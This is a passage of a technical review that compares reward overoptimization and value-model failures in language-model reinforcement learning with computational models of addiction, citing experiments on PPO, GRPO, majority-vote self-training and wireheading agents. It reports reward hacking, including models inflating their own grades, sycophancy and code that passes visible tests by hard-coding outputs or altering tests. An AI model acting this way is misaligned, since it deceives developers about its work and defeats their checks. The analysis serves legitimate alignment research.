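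Many developers have dropped the value model from reinforcement learning. Shan and colleagues explain that an accurate one is difficult and expensive to train for a large language model. Two popular replacements are group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which both draw several responses to each prompt and compare their scores. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

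Both calculations give an overscored response the same advantage as one that deserves its score. Suppose four responses are equally good, but the reward model gives them scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5. RLOO gives the overscored response an advantage of 4 and each of the others −1.33. With GRPO, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO's advantage can't exceed 1.73 in a group of four, however large the scoring error. This limits the error's effect on the update, but training still makes responses like the overscored one more likely.

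This argument rests on the arithmetic, whereas the evidence on best-of-n and DPO comes from direct measurement. But it is hard to see how GRPO could avoid overoptimization, since the score is its only information about quality.

Adding a value model would not protect the policy either. A value model learns to predict the reward model's score, including its mistakes. As overscored responses become more common, an accurate value model predicts higher scores, even if the answers are getting worse.

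### What the looser meaning of "critic" keeps and loses

Some people use "critic" for any learned component that evaluates the actor. Barto's usage comes close to this, since he counts the source of primary reward as a "fixed critic". In this sense, the reward model and the ventral striatum are both critics, and in both systems an actor follows a critic whose evaluation is too high.

The looser meaning of "critic" has some merit, because both actors have access to quality only through the numbers they receive, and both will repeat whatever earns high numbers. It also suits DPO, where the policy serves as its own reward model, so there are no separate parts to match.

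The value model and the reward model differ in how their errors get corrected. If the value model predicts 0.9 and the response earns 0.4, δ is negative and the prediction falls. Every finished response tests the value model in this way. Nothing tests the reward model during training, because its score is the target the value model learns to predict. Redish's floor on δ matters because it disables a correction that a critic normally has, whereas a reward model that scores responses too high can stay wrong without such a floor.

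Process reward models score each step of a solution, as value models do, but the training algorithm adds their scores to the reward. The timing of the scores therefore does not determine whether a model is a reward model or a critic. Shan and colleagues describe process reward models as highly susceptible to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task well. The researchers consider value models resistant to it because a value estimate serves as a baseline and leaves the training objective unchanged on average. However, only some errors in a value model leave the objective unchanged on average.

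### Errors that cancel

A policy-gradient method such as PPO changes the policy's weights in the direction that raises the average reward. Each sampled action a contributes its advantage multiplied by ∇ln π(a | s), the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. Suppose the value model overestimates the current state by b(s), an amount that does not depend on the action. Every advantage is then too low by b(s). The average effect on the update is −b(s) times

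Σ π(a | s) ∇ln π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible actions. The first step holds because π∇ln π equals ∇π, and the second because the probabilities always add up to 1. The error therefore has no effect on the average update, however large it is.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with a 50% chance. The good one gets a reward of 1 and the bad one gets 0, so the correct value is 0.5. Suppose also that the policy has a single weight, the logarithm of the good response's odds. At even odds, a good response changes this weight by half its advantage, and a bad one by minus half its advantage.

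| Value estimate | Update after the good response | Update after the bad response | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 (10 too high) | −4.75 | 5.25 | 0.25 |

With the inflated value, both responses fall far short of the expected reward. The average update is the same, but individual updates are noisier. Their standard deviation is now 5, so it would take 400 responses to reduce the noise in their average to 0.25, the size of the average update.

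Real training uses finite batches, so this noise can do harm. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, point out a further complication specific to PPO. PPO reuses each batch for several updates, and a token stops contributing once its probability has moved past a limit. Which limit applies depends on the sign of the advantage, which an inflated value can reverse. The average PPO update may therefore change even though the average plain policy gradient does not.

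The cancellation also depends on how the actor learns. The simple rule often used to model the striatum changes only the tendency to repeat the action just taken, in proportion to δ. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* describes a one-step version in which the critic learns the average reward V in a state, regardless of the action, and the tendency to repeat the chosen action changes in proportion to r − V.

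Suppose a learner takes the good action 90% of the time, its value estimate is 10 too high, and it chooses based on the difference between its tendencies towards the good and bad actions. The good action's tendency receives nine out of ten of the large reductions, so the learner drifts towards the bad action. A policy gradient avoids this by taking smaller steps for common actions. It changes the log-odds of the good action by 0.1 times the advantage after the good action and by −0.9 times the advantage after the bad one, so an error shared by both cancels on average (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). An inflated value could therefore be harmless on average in a language model but harmful in a rat whose actor followed the simpler rule.

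### Errors that reach the policy

The proof covers an error in the value of the state the learner leaves, but not an error in the value of the state it enters, because the state it enters depends on the action.

Suppose a policy can write token A or token B next, and either gives a 50% chance of a correct answer. The value model correctly assigns 0.5 to the current state and to the state after B, but it assigns 0.7 to the state after A. With no reward yet, δ is 0.2 for A and 0 for B. If training uses these errors as advantages, it favours A even though A is no better than B. More data won't help, because the error is systematic. Estimating an advantage from a later value instead of waiting for the outcome is called bootstrapping.

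Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced the method that PPO usually uses to control this problem. It adds up the current prediction error and later ones with shrinking weights:

advantage = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

where λ is between 0 and 1. In the example, the overestimate comes back one step later with the opposite sign. The learner leaves a state valued at 0.7 that is really worth 0.5, so if the next value is correct, δ₁ averages −0.2. Token A's average advantage is then 0.2 − 0.2λ. That is 0.2 when λ is 0, 0.01 when λ is 0.95 and zero when λ is 1.

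When λ is 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the reward that followed minus V(old). Schulman and colleagues show that this estimate adds no bias, however wrong the value model is. But it is noisy because it includes the effects of every chance event between the token and the end of the response. A lower λ reduces the noise but lets errors in later value estimates affect the policy.

Redish's D behaves differently from either kind of value error. When the value model overestimates a state, the learner gains the error on entering the state and loses it on leaving. Schulman and colleagues relate this to reward shaping, a technique that adds Φ(new) − Φ(old) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. These additions sum to −Φ(start) on any route to the end, so they cannot favour one route over another. D is added only on the transition where the drug arrives, and nothing subtracts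 it afterwards, so it raises the total for a route through the drug by D. Setting λ to 1 would remove the effect of a wrong V but keep the full effect of D.

### Value models that started as reward models

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that initializing the value model with a copy of a reward model's weights can ruin training. Developers often do this, and the choice seems natural because both networks read text and output a number.

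Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where solutions need a long chain of reasoning. A program checked the final answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. With ordinary PPO, the model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy on test problems fell. The reward depended only on the final answer and did not obviously favor short responses, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

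A reward model learns to score complete responses. It tends to give partial responses low scores because they are unfinished. A value model initialized with the same weights therefore makes predictions that are too low early in the response and rise towards the end. This rise makes δ positive at successive tokens, even though nothing has improved. Yuan and colleagues found that early tokens received the most inflated advantages, and they conclude that this led the language model to write shorter responses.

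That explanation is incomplete, because an advantage that is too high by the same amount for every possible next token cancels on average. The error doesn't cancel here because it is larger for stopping than for continuing. Suppose 100 tokens remain, the true expected reward stays constant, and the predicted value starts 1 too low and climbs by 0.01 per token. With λ at 0.95, continuing has a false advantage of about 0.2, because later increases are discounted more. Stopping has a false advantage of 1, because the reward arrives immediately and is compared with a prediction that is 1 too low. If a short answer were as likely to be right as a long one, training would push the model to stop.

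Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). They first sampled responses from the frozen policy and trained the value model to predict the actual outcomes of those responses. Then, while training the policy, they used λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.006 in the value target for a token a hundred tokens earlier, so the value model would be trained mostly on its own predictions.

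With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), GRPO solved 35.8% and VC-PPO solved 41.9%. Giving the value model its own pretraining eliminated the collapse in length, which is good evidence that the bad starting values caused it.

VC-PPO worked best with the policy's λ below the unbiased value of 1. It solved 41.9% of the problems with λ at 0.99 but only 29.4% with λ at 1, so some bias was worth accepting in return for less noise. Yuan and colleagues also claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation correctly drops V(old), but the values of later states remain in the formula whenever λ is below 1. Schulman and colleagues' analysis shows that errors in those values bias the update.

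An overlapping team at the same company, ByteDance, reported similar results a month later. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined both changes with five others and removed them one at a time:

| Training method | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the value model | 33 |
| DAPO, a method with no value model | 50 |
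| VAPO, complete | 60 |

Under ordinary PPO, the model ended up answering without any reasoning. Among other changes, *VAPO* raises λ for longer responses, to 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. This increases the weight of the final reward a hundred tokens before the end from 0.006 to 0.13 for the shorter response and 0.82 for the longer one, though the weight at the start is still almost zero. Without this change, the score was 45%.

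These failures look quite different from overoptimization. When a policy exploits a reward model, the proxy reward keeps rising while quality falls. Here the reward measured accuracy, and accuracy was poor, so the policy was failing even by the standard it was trained on. The reward did not come from a learned reward model, so value-model failures can happen without one. Overoptimization can also happen without a value model, as it does in best-of-n.

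### Critics that stay flat

A value model can also fail because its predictions change too little within a response. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO. At 19 points in each of 64 responses, they had the policy finish the answer 128 to 256 times and recorded how often it succeeded. The success rate often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, for example after a key step, but the value model's predictions hardly moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this value flattening.

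They offer two explanations. The first concerns the training target. With λ at 1 and a reward only at the end, the value model has to predict the same outcome R at every token. The average squared error over a response is then

(average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions within the response

Suppose a value model predicts 0.2 early in a response and 0.8 later. Whether the answer turns out to be correct or wrong, the average squared error is 0.34, while a flat prediction of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with enough responses through the same state, the best prediction is still that state's true value. But a language model rarely writes the same half-finished answer twice, so the value model usually sees one outcome per state and has to generalize.

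The other explanation is that neighbouring states differ by a single token. Their updates point in similar directions, so training pulls their predictions together.

To fix this, Li and colleagues trained the value model at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus one near the end of long responses. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. With three random points instead, the smaller model scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, so the improvement depended on where the points were and did not come just from using fewer of them.

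This resembles one reading of the recordings from cocaine-treated rats, in which the critic gives every state the same value. δ then equals the immediate reward, so an expected drink strengthens the last action on every trial. A perfectly flat value model has a milder effect in language-model training, because a finished response has no future value and δ at the last token is r − c, where r is the reward and c is the flat prediction. If the language model earns 1 every time and c has reached 1, learning stops. With λ at 1, every token in a response gets the same advantage, r − c, much as in GRPO. A flat value model therefore loses the main benefit of having a value model, but it doesn't keep strengthening actions whose reward is already expected.

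The two cases also differ in what the critic fails to distinguish. Li and colleagues found that during training the value model became better at separating successful responses from unsuccessful ones, but worse at tracking changes within a response. The rats' ventral neurons stopped distinguishing two odours that began different kinds of trial, which is closer to a value model confusing two prompts. The value model also flattened during ordinary training, without a drug or other outside influence.

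A flat or missing critic should do the most harm when reward depends on a long series of actions. *Silencing the Critics* makes this prediction for cocaine-treated rats, and adds that they might learn simple tasks faster because no inaccurate early predictions would mislead them. Earlier experiments gave some support to the idea of faster learning. Cocaine-treated rats learned their first odour task slightly faster than usual, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and rats with damage to the nucleus accumbens showed a similar improvement.

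### Attempts to bring the critic back

If a solution starts well and fails because of one mistake near the end, GRPO discourages the good steps along with the bad one. Shan and colleagues wanted to restore credit assignment for individual steps, and argue that the usual value model is too limited to do this. It processes the text once and outputs a number, but judging whether a partial proof will succeed may take many steps of reasoning.

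They tested this by training value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy. The larger models were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between repeated runs. The researchers then trained value models that write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. These models were more accurate at every size, and their accuracy increased with size.

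The reasoning value model picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the usual value model and 12.5% for guessing.

The gains for the policy were smaller. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the reasoning value model, a method that Shan and colleagues call Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. GenAC needed about 2.1 times as much computation per training step as standard PPO. VC-PPO's lead over GRPO was much smaller than in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, who used a larger model and different training data, so how much a good critic helps evidently depends on the setting.

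All of these experiments rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, so they don't show what a better value model would do when the reward model is flawed. The better value model would predict the flawed score more accurately and give the policy more precise credit for raising it, which could well make overoptimization happen sooner.

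## Whether the two failures share a structure

In both failures, the actor learns from each action's true advantage plus an error, and it gets better at earning the sum. One update rule can describe both failures, which makes it easier to see where they differ.

### One update rule for both

Let A(a) be the true advantage of action a, and e(a) the error in the signal. Suppose that each round of learning multiplies the probability of every action by exp(η[A(a) + e(a)]), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Real algorithms only approximate this update, but it is easy to analyse. For a small learning rate η, the averages over the actor's own actions change as follows:

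rise in A + e: η Var(A + e)

rise in A: η [Var(A) + Cov(A, e)]

Var (variance) is how much a quantity varies across the actor's actions, and Cov (covariance) is how much two quantities rise and fall together. A variance can't be negative, so as long as the errors stay fixed, the average training signal never falls. True quality falls if Cov(A, e) is less than −Var(A), which happens when the errors favour the worse actions strongly enough.

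In the earlier example, a left turn at the junction leads to a cocaine lever with a real reward of 1, and a right turn leads to food worth 2. If the rat turns each way half the time, the true advantages are −0.5 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.25. After 1,000 visits the critic values the lever at 3.41, an error of 2.41 that affects only the left turn. The covariance between the error and the true advantage is then −0.60, so true quality falls by 0.35η in the next round.

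The calculation is the same if we replace the left turn with a padded summary that has a gold reward of 1 and a reward-model score of 3.41, and the right turn with a clear summary that has a correct score of 2.

The formula needs a standard of true quality. The developers' intentions provide one in language-model training, but nobody has specified one for a rat. Redish's model treats the drug's ordinary reward R as genuine and only D as an error, but a biologist who judged quality by survival might count R as an error too.

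The two failures do share a structure, but it is so general that it fits almost any way of training an actor on wrong numbers. It also covers the hand-written legal reward that favoured jargon and the badly initialized value model that made PPO's answers shorter. The shared structure is therefore not enough to show that addiction and overoptimization are closely related.

### Where the errors differ

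The table splits the drug into two cases, with and without a floor on δ. Without the floor, Redish's surge D acts as extra reward. Adding the floor changes most of the answers in the table.

| Property | Drug as extra reward | Drug with a floor on δ | Overoptimized reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error enters | The reward, r | δ, after the subtraction of V(old) | The reward, r |
| Whether learning can cancel it | δ falls to zero, but the preference remains | No | δ falls to zero, but the preference remains |
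| Whether it exists before the actor searches for it | Yes, as an effect of the drug | The floor does, but the inflated value does not | Yes, in the scores the network would give |
| Whether its size depends on the actor's optimization | No, it is the same at every dose | The inflated value grows with repetition | Yes, the actor moves towards larger errors |
| Whether the evaluator changes | The critic changes, then settles | The critic keeps changing | The reward model stays fixed |
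| Outcome | Stable bad policy | Runaway value | Usually a stable bad policy |

When a critic learns to predict an error in the reward, it cancels the error in the sense that δ falls to zero and learning stops. The actor still keeps the preference it has already acquired. Cancelling the error in the sense of removing that preference would require someone to correct the reward itself.

The size of the error distinguishes the two failures less clearly than the table suggests. A rat in Redish's model gets the same dopamine surge, D, from every dose, however it reaches the lever, whereas a language model can keep finding text that the reward model overrates even more. But people also look for stronger drugs and faster ways of taking them. Someone who moves from chewing coca leaves to smoking crack cocaine has found an input that produces a larger surge, which is closer to what the language model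 does.

The outcome of training against a flawed reward model depends on the training objective. With a KL penalty and a limited range of scores, there is a best policy for the flawed reward, and training can settle on it. Without the penalty, the policy may drift further, but training still does not push the value model to predict more reward than the reward model gives.

If the drug is extra reward, it resembles a wrong reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes pleasure-giving drugs as directly increasing reward, like the electrodes experimenters put into rats' brains in the 1950s. The actor keeps choosing the drug because it produces more reward, as measured by the only signal the actor has.

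Training from human feedback doesn't normally include anything like the floor on δ. To create one, a programmer would have to add a rule that raised δ to at least 0.025 whenever a response contained, say, a particular phrase. The value model's prediction just before the phrase would then rise each time the phrase appeared, eventually exceeding any score the reward model could give.

The animal evidence favours the account of the drug's effect that more closely resembles a flawed reward model, because rats learned to expect less from a reduced dose of cocaine.

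### Heroin and human values

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about people. Some propose that human values are roughly the outputs of the brain's critic. On this view, someone who values freedom has a critic that predicts a lot of future reward when they think about it. The idea appeals to these researchers partly because an AI system with the same design would have a single component that engineers could inspect and adjust.

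A common objection is that heroin would strongly excite almost anyone's reward system, but people who avoid it don't really prefer it. On this view, the preference is in the actor, which a person's whole history has trained. If the person became addicted and started to value heroin, that change would be in the actor too.

Defenders of the proposal reply that the critic also contributes when people plan. A person who considers withdrawal and a ruined life gets a low estimate from the critic and avoids the drug, while someone who thinks only about the high gets a much better estimate.

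The two sides partly use "critic" for different things. The response that heroin would cause when taken counts as reward, r, while the estimate that guides a plan counts as value, V. A drug can have a very high r and, for someone who has never taken it, a low V.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, describes the brain as an actor-critic learner that also plans with a model of the world. In his account, innate drives, such as hunger and the wish to be liked, supply the reward, and a separate learned value function judges plans. Before a person tries an addictive drug, the value function has learned nothing from it directly and may reject a plan to take it. Trying the drug updates the value function, and the person then wants to take it again.

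Some people change their own reward to match their values. Byrnes gives the examples of disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, and naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

His account treats the drug as a source of reward and points to a difference missing from the table. A person can reject a drug before trying it, whereas a language model in standard training has to write a response before anything evaluates it. The policy rarely produces text that was improbable at the start of training, which gives it some protection, but only until it happens to produce an overrated response.

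### Giving a drug to an artificial agent

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) made an early attempt to apply the addiction model to AI in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wanted to study wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its reward signal instead of doing its task. Their agent played Snake, a game in which a snake grows longer as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or its own body. They added a "drug" fruit that gave k times the reward of a seed but made the snake grow by u cells instead of one, which made the rest of the game harder.

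Behzadan and colleagues cite Redish and explain that learning cannot cancel the drug's dopamine surge, but they model the drug as an ordinary reward multiplied by k. Their agent used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state, and nothing stopped it from predicting the drug's reward correctly. Their model therefore lacks the floor on prediction error that makes the drug's value grow without limit in Redish's model.

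Under their definition, an agent is addicted if taking the drug leaves it in a state with a lower future value and it still prefers the drug because the immediate reward outweighs the loss. But if the agent's values are correct, making this choice maximizes its discounted reward. Its behaviour is a failure only if the experimenter decides that the drug's reward shouldn't count, or that the agent discounts the future too heavily.

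They derive a condition that is sufficient for the agent to prefer the drug:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

where n is the width of the board, L₀ is the snake's starting length, and γ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the most seeds the snake could ever eat, so the condition requires the drug's extra reward to exceed everything the agent could lose. They also require k to be less than u, so that filling the board with drugs earns less than filling it with seeds.

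On their 8 by 8 board, with a starting length of 4, the right-hand side is 60. They report that k = 6 and u = 8 satisfy both conditions, but with γ at 0.9, the left-hand side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6. To exceed 60, k would have to be more than 55 and u at least 56. A single drug would then make a 4-cell snake grow to at least 60 cells on a board with 64. Failing to meet a sufficient condition doesn't rule out a preference for the drug, but the experiment did not test the condition.

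Behzadan and colleagues compared the k = 6 drug with a weaker one (k = 1.5, u = 4) and with a baseline in which the fruit gave no reward and no growth. They trained each version 20 times. The baseline agents scored best, while both groups of drug agents settled into worse play. The drug agents ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that these agents may have explored too little and got stuck in a mediocre strategy.

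Even the lower scores are hard to interpret. The fruit made the snake longer in both drug versions but not in the baseline, so the agents may have played worse because the game was harder rather than because of the fruit's reward. A version in which the fruit lengthened the snake but gave no reward would have separated the two explanations.

A later experiment gives a clearer result. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents with PPO to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents earned rewards both for this and for relieving three simulated needs that built up over time. In some runs, they could also press a button that reset all three needs at once.

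The reward for relief equals the fall in a measure of total need. Over an episode it adds up to the starting level minus the final level, so no policy can collect more than 0.75 from it. On each of the 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route to the goal that earned more than that in total. The best policy therefore never abandons the task, although it may press the button once or twice.

PPO solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it, even though the combined reward still favoured reaching the goal. A wrong optimum therefore cannot explain the result. Metoyer calls it wireheading, but the agents' choices stayed close to random, which looks more like a failure to learn the better policy than compulsion. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored performance in every run in which Metoyer tried it. In Redish's model, by contrast, the drug's value keeps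 growing and would eventually outweigh any fixed penalty.

### Addictions without a drug

The distinction between corrupting an evaluator from inside and exploiting it from outside seems natural for a drug and a reward model. The drug adds an error to the learning signal regardless of what the evaluator would have computed, while the policy produces outputs that an intact reward model scores wrongly. Compulsive gambling is harder to classify, because the gambler takes no drug but can behave much like someone who does.

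Kato, Shimomura and colleagues review several models of such cases in *Computational models of behavioral addictions*. One, by Redish and others, starts from how a gambler sorts experience into states. A big win may lead the gambler to believe that winning and losing are separate situations, when both come from the same machine.

Suppose each play costs 1 and the machine pays 10 on one play in twenty, an average loss of 0.5. A learner with a single state for the machine would learn this average, but a learner with two states gives the winning state a value of 9 and the losing state a value of −1. Further losses don't reduce the 9, because the learner assigns them to the losing state. Whenever something suggests that this is a winning day, the critic predicts a profit of 9. The reward and the formula for δ are correct, and the error comes entirely from how the learner classifies its situation.

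Shimomura and others propose a different source of error. After a long habit of obtaining a reward, a person may represent the steps towards it too coarsely, and this representation may become rigid. A simplified example shows how this could keep δ positive at the reward. Suppose a rat passes through ten places in a row and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the last, but its critic can store only one value for all ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, that value settles at about 0.53. The prediction error on every trial is then about 0.47 at the reward and −0.053 at each of the nine earlier steps.

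The critic cannot represent the correct values, so it cannot fully predict the reward however long it learns. The positive error persists, much as it would with Redish's floor, although the value has stopped growing. A lasting positive error at the reward is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a drug or of a floor on δ.

These mechanisms lie partly in the learner and partly in its environment. The faulty representation belongs to the learner, but it does harm only in certain environments, such as casinos, which design their machines to keep people playing. Kato and colleagues note that rewards that arrive after an unpredictable number of attempts may be an important factor in behavioural addictions.

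Kato and colleagues say that no one has yet run an experiment designed to test the models' proposed mechanisms, so direct evidence for the models is thin. They also describe studies that found unusual reward processing across several behavioural addictions, which suggests that the learning signal may be abnormal even without a drug.

### Models that supply their own reward

Self-graded training puts the evaluator inside the system it evaluates. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, under three conditions. In the first, the models completed a task and gave their own work a grade between 0 and 1, which was used as the reward. In the second, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external measure of quality. In the third, they did not grade themselves.

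When the larger model graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, quality reached about 0.20. The average grade exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Self-grading alone therefore accounts for much of the gap, and tying grades to reward accounts for the rest. The absolute size of these gaps is hard to interpret because the quality measure counts overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low.

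Africa and Ting prove that if a top grade always gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives less, manipulation beats honest work. The proof explains why grades rise, but not why quality should fall, since a model can do good work and give itself a top grade. In the update rule, the change in quality depends on the covariance between quality and the reward. Once every answer gets a top grade, this covariance is zero, so training pushes quality neither up nor down. This fits the smaller model's arithmetic results, where it inflated its grades but still got 75% of the answers right.

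Some systems replace explicit grades with a vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each math problem and rewarded the solutions that gave the most common answer. At first the model improved about as fast as it did when rewarded for matching the correct answers. On the largest set of problems, performance peaked after 400–600 training steps, then fell sharply while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same answer to every problem.

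*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that answered "0" to different science questions. In one case, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed. The model could still do this calculation, but training had made its final answer independent of the working.

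*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains the feedback mathematically. If an update moved the policy all the way to the best policy for the current vote, under a KL penalty of strength β, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/β). At β = 1, a majority answer that starts with a probability of 40% would reach 64%, 83% and 93% after one, two and three such updates. Real updates are smaller but still push the policy toward the majority answer, whether or not it is right.

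Experiments by He et al. show the same pattern. They trained a model separately on 25 individual problems, using its own confidence as the reward. Training changed whether the model's answer was correct for only three of them, and for the rest it strengthened the model's initial preference. On a large set of problems, training with majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even with their most stable settings.

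The mathematical result predicts that the answers to each problem will converge on that problem's initial majority answer, so it doesn't explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw one answer spread across almost all problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to coupling, in which an update on one problem also changes the answers to others. Removing a direction that the updates shared prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, correcting only the imbalance among answers in a network let another shared pattern take over.

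This self-reinforcement partly resembles Redish's model, in which each dose raises the value that makes the next dose more likely. But the reward from a vote is at most 1, and once all the responses agree, none has an advantage over the others. Learning then stops at a bad policy, without the value growing indefinitely.

The distinction between inside and outside does not help much when a policy is trained on its own majority vote. The evaluator changes with every update because the policy produces the votes, but nobody has added an error to its output. Self-reward does not always fail, since it produced real gains early in training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when a majority vote can replace an external check.

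### An evaluator that changes with the policy

A changing evaluator can make the error smaller or larger, depending on what it learns from. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on all majority votes with training that left out the incorrect ones. When all the votes were included, wrong answers reinforced themselves, and the votes' accuracy kept falling before performance collapsed. Leaving out the incorrect votes kept performance stable, but this required correct answers that were independent of the model.

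In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a new proxy reward model, separate from the policy, in each of four rounds. The current policy generated pairs of responses, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained the proxy on these choices. They then optimized a policy with 410 million parameters against the proxy.

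In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. The proxy had by then been trained on new judgments of the kind of text the policy had started to write. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The gold standard was a learned model, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred the final responses.

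In the majority-vote experiments, the policy's outputs also determined the labels, and errors grew. Here the policy supplied only the responses, and the labels came from elsewhere. This suggests it is more useful to ask whether the evaluator receives corrections that the actor doesn't control than whether the error began inside or outside. An ordinary critic receives such corrections unless something like Redish's floor blocks them, while a reward model receives them only if developers retrain it on fresh judgments between rounds.

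Correcting the evaluator did not always fix the policy. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original policy at the start of each round. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to its responses becoming less varied.

If a policy writes nearly the same response every time, both Var(A) and Cov(A, e) in the update rule are close to zero, so even a perfect reward model could improve it only slowly. A rat that always turned towards the cocaine lever would have the same difficulty, because its actor could not learn from food it never reached.

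## Whether a remedy for one failure would work on the other

If addiction and overoptimization share a structure, a fix for one should have a working counterpart for the other. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, so all claims below about how a remedy would work in the other system are inferences. Wang and colleagues group the remedies for language models by whether they make the reward less crude, restrain the optimization, or update the evaluator along with the policy. Addiction treatments mostly act on the alternatives to the drug, on what follows a drug cue, or on the drug's effect in the brain.

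### Holding the policy back

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on the same tasks. The table gives the results for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Gaming means passing visible tests by hard-coding the outputs or changing the tests.

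| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Code gaming (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO with no remedy | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
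| Auditor that discounts suspect scores | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The KL penalty removed 41% of the increase in sycophancy, but also 26% of the gain in helpfulness. The tradeoff was worse for code, where the penalty removed 25% of the increase in gaming and 42% of the gain in tests passed. We would expect this from a penalty that applies to every change in the policy, good or bad. *ARMOR* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which a penalty of β = 1 made training stagnate.

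*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't repair the proxy. Staying close to the starting policy may also be unsafe in the long run. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset led to more reward hacking when the policy later trained on its own outputs.

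Early stopping also limits the actor, but developers have to know when to stop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that stopping when the proxy reward levels off can be too late. Developers need some evidence of quality that the optimizer cannot influence. Aouad and colleagues derived a rule for the KL budget that gives a rough guide, but it doesn't replace that evidence.

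Stopping early would also help in Redish's model. In the worked example, the critic's value for the lever is about right after 36 doses, 16% too high after 100 and more than three times too high after 1,000. But δ stays positive as the value passes the correct level, so it doesn't show when to stop.

### A KL penalty against a drug

Suppose a learner can choose a drug or an equally good alternative. The error on the drug action stays at D, and the error on the alternative stays at zero. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β:

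π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(A(a)/β)

where A(a) is the advantage of action a. The same exponential form appears in statistical physics and control theory, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) explains. In this case, the two advantages differ only by D, so

log-odds of the drug = starting log-odds + D/β

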